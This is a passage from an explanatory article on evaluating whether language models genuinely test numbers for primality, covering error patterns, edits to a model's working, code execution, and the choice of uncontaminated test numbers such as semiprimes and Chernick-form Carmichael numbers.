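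Errors can also help identify which procedure a model uses. In trial division, a product of two large primes has only one divisor in the range to be checked. If the model gets that division wrong, it calls the composite number prime. In Miller–Rabin, a wrong squaring almost always makes a prime look composite, while a composite still looks composite. So a model that attempts Miller–Rabin with occasional slips should make its errors almost entirely on primes.

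Correct steps are still not enough, as GPT-4's answer on 4,323 shows, because the conclusion must depend on them. A researcher can test this by editing the working and letting the model continue from there. For example, the researcher could change one squaring in a correct Miller–Rabin calculation for a prime. If the model continues from the false value and ends with "composite", the working determines its answer. If it still answers "prime" without noticing the change, the answer probably came from somewhere else. (A model that notices and corrects the false value is also using the working.)

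### When a computer does the calculation

A model that can write and run code can test numbers far too large to test by writing out the steps. GPT-5 did this with 100-digit numbers in Singhal and colleagues' experiment. This success shows that the model can choose and write down a suitable algorithm, but not that the network itself can test a number.

Sun and colleagues gave their models a function that returns whether a number is prime, so a model only has to recognise the question and copy the number correctly. Writing the test from scratch is better evidence that a model knows how to test for primality, and a researcher can read the program to see whether it is a general test or only, say, the Fermat test with one base.

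*Evaluating Frontier LLMs on PhD-Level Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) asked Claude to prove that at least half of the possible bases in the Miller–Rabin test reveal a Carmichael number to be composite. Claude correctly stated Korselt's criterion and the steps of the test. This is evidence that it knows the algorithm, but not that it could carry out 39 squarings without a mistake.

Whether a calculation counts as a shortcut depends on what the question is meant to measure. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) describes a model that had to find six consecutive primes from their 32-digit product. The model took the sixth root, about 200,162, tested the odd numbers nearby for primality, and multiplied candidates until the product matched. The paper counts this as a failure to use the intended number theory. But the method is valid, and a researcher testing whether a model can find primes would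 count it as a success.

### Choosing numbers that are not in the training text

The numbers between 1,000 and 20,000 are a poor test of whether a model calculates, because they include only 2,094 primes. A table labelling every number in this range takes about 9,500 bits, which about 2,600 parameters could store at 3.6 bits each. GPT-4 evidently did not use such a table, but a newer model that scored 100% might use one.

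Random 12-digit numbers are much safer to test with, because a plain list of the primes up to 10^12 would fill about half a trillion characters, and a model is very unlikely to have stored more than a tiny part of it. Researchers should still leave out numbers with a special form, such as 2^p − 1, and any that turn up in a web search. Changing the question can also help, for example by asking whether a number is prime or ends in a prime, the rule proposed in *Primender Sequence* (2025).

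The composites should be chosen as carefully as the primes. For each 12-digit prime, the researcher can multiply two random six-digit primes whose product has a similar size and the same last digit. A model that checks only small divisors will then score 50%. Finding the factors would be hard for a network. In *Semiprime Factorization with Discrete Diffusion and Beam Search* (2026), networks trained briefly to factor products of two primes made almost no progress once each factor had 24 binary digits. But a model can use the Fermat test to reject these composites without finding a factor.

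Carmichael numbers are harder to choose, because small ones such as 561 and 1,729 appear in many textbooks, and complete lists of larger ones are public. Jack Chernick published a formula in 1939 that gives new ones. If 6k + 1, 12k + 1 and 18k + 1 are all prime, their product is a Carmichael number. For example, k = 1 gives 7 × 13 × 19 = 1,729. A computer can try random ten-digit values of k until all three factors are prime, which produces Carmichael numbers of more than 30 digits that are almost certainly not in any list. They all leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 36, so the primes and ordinary composites in the same test should too.
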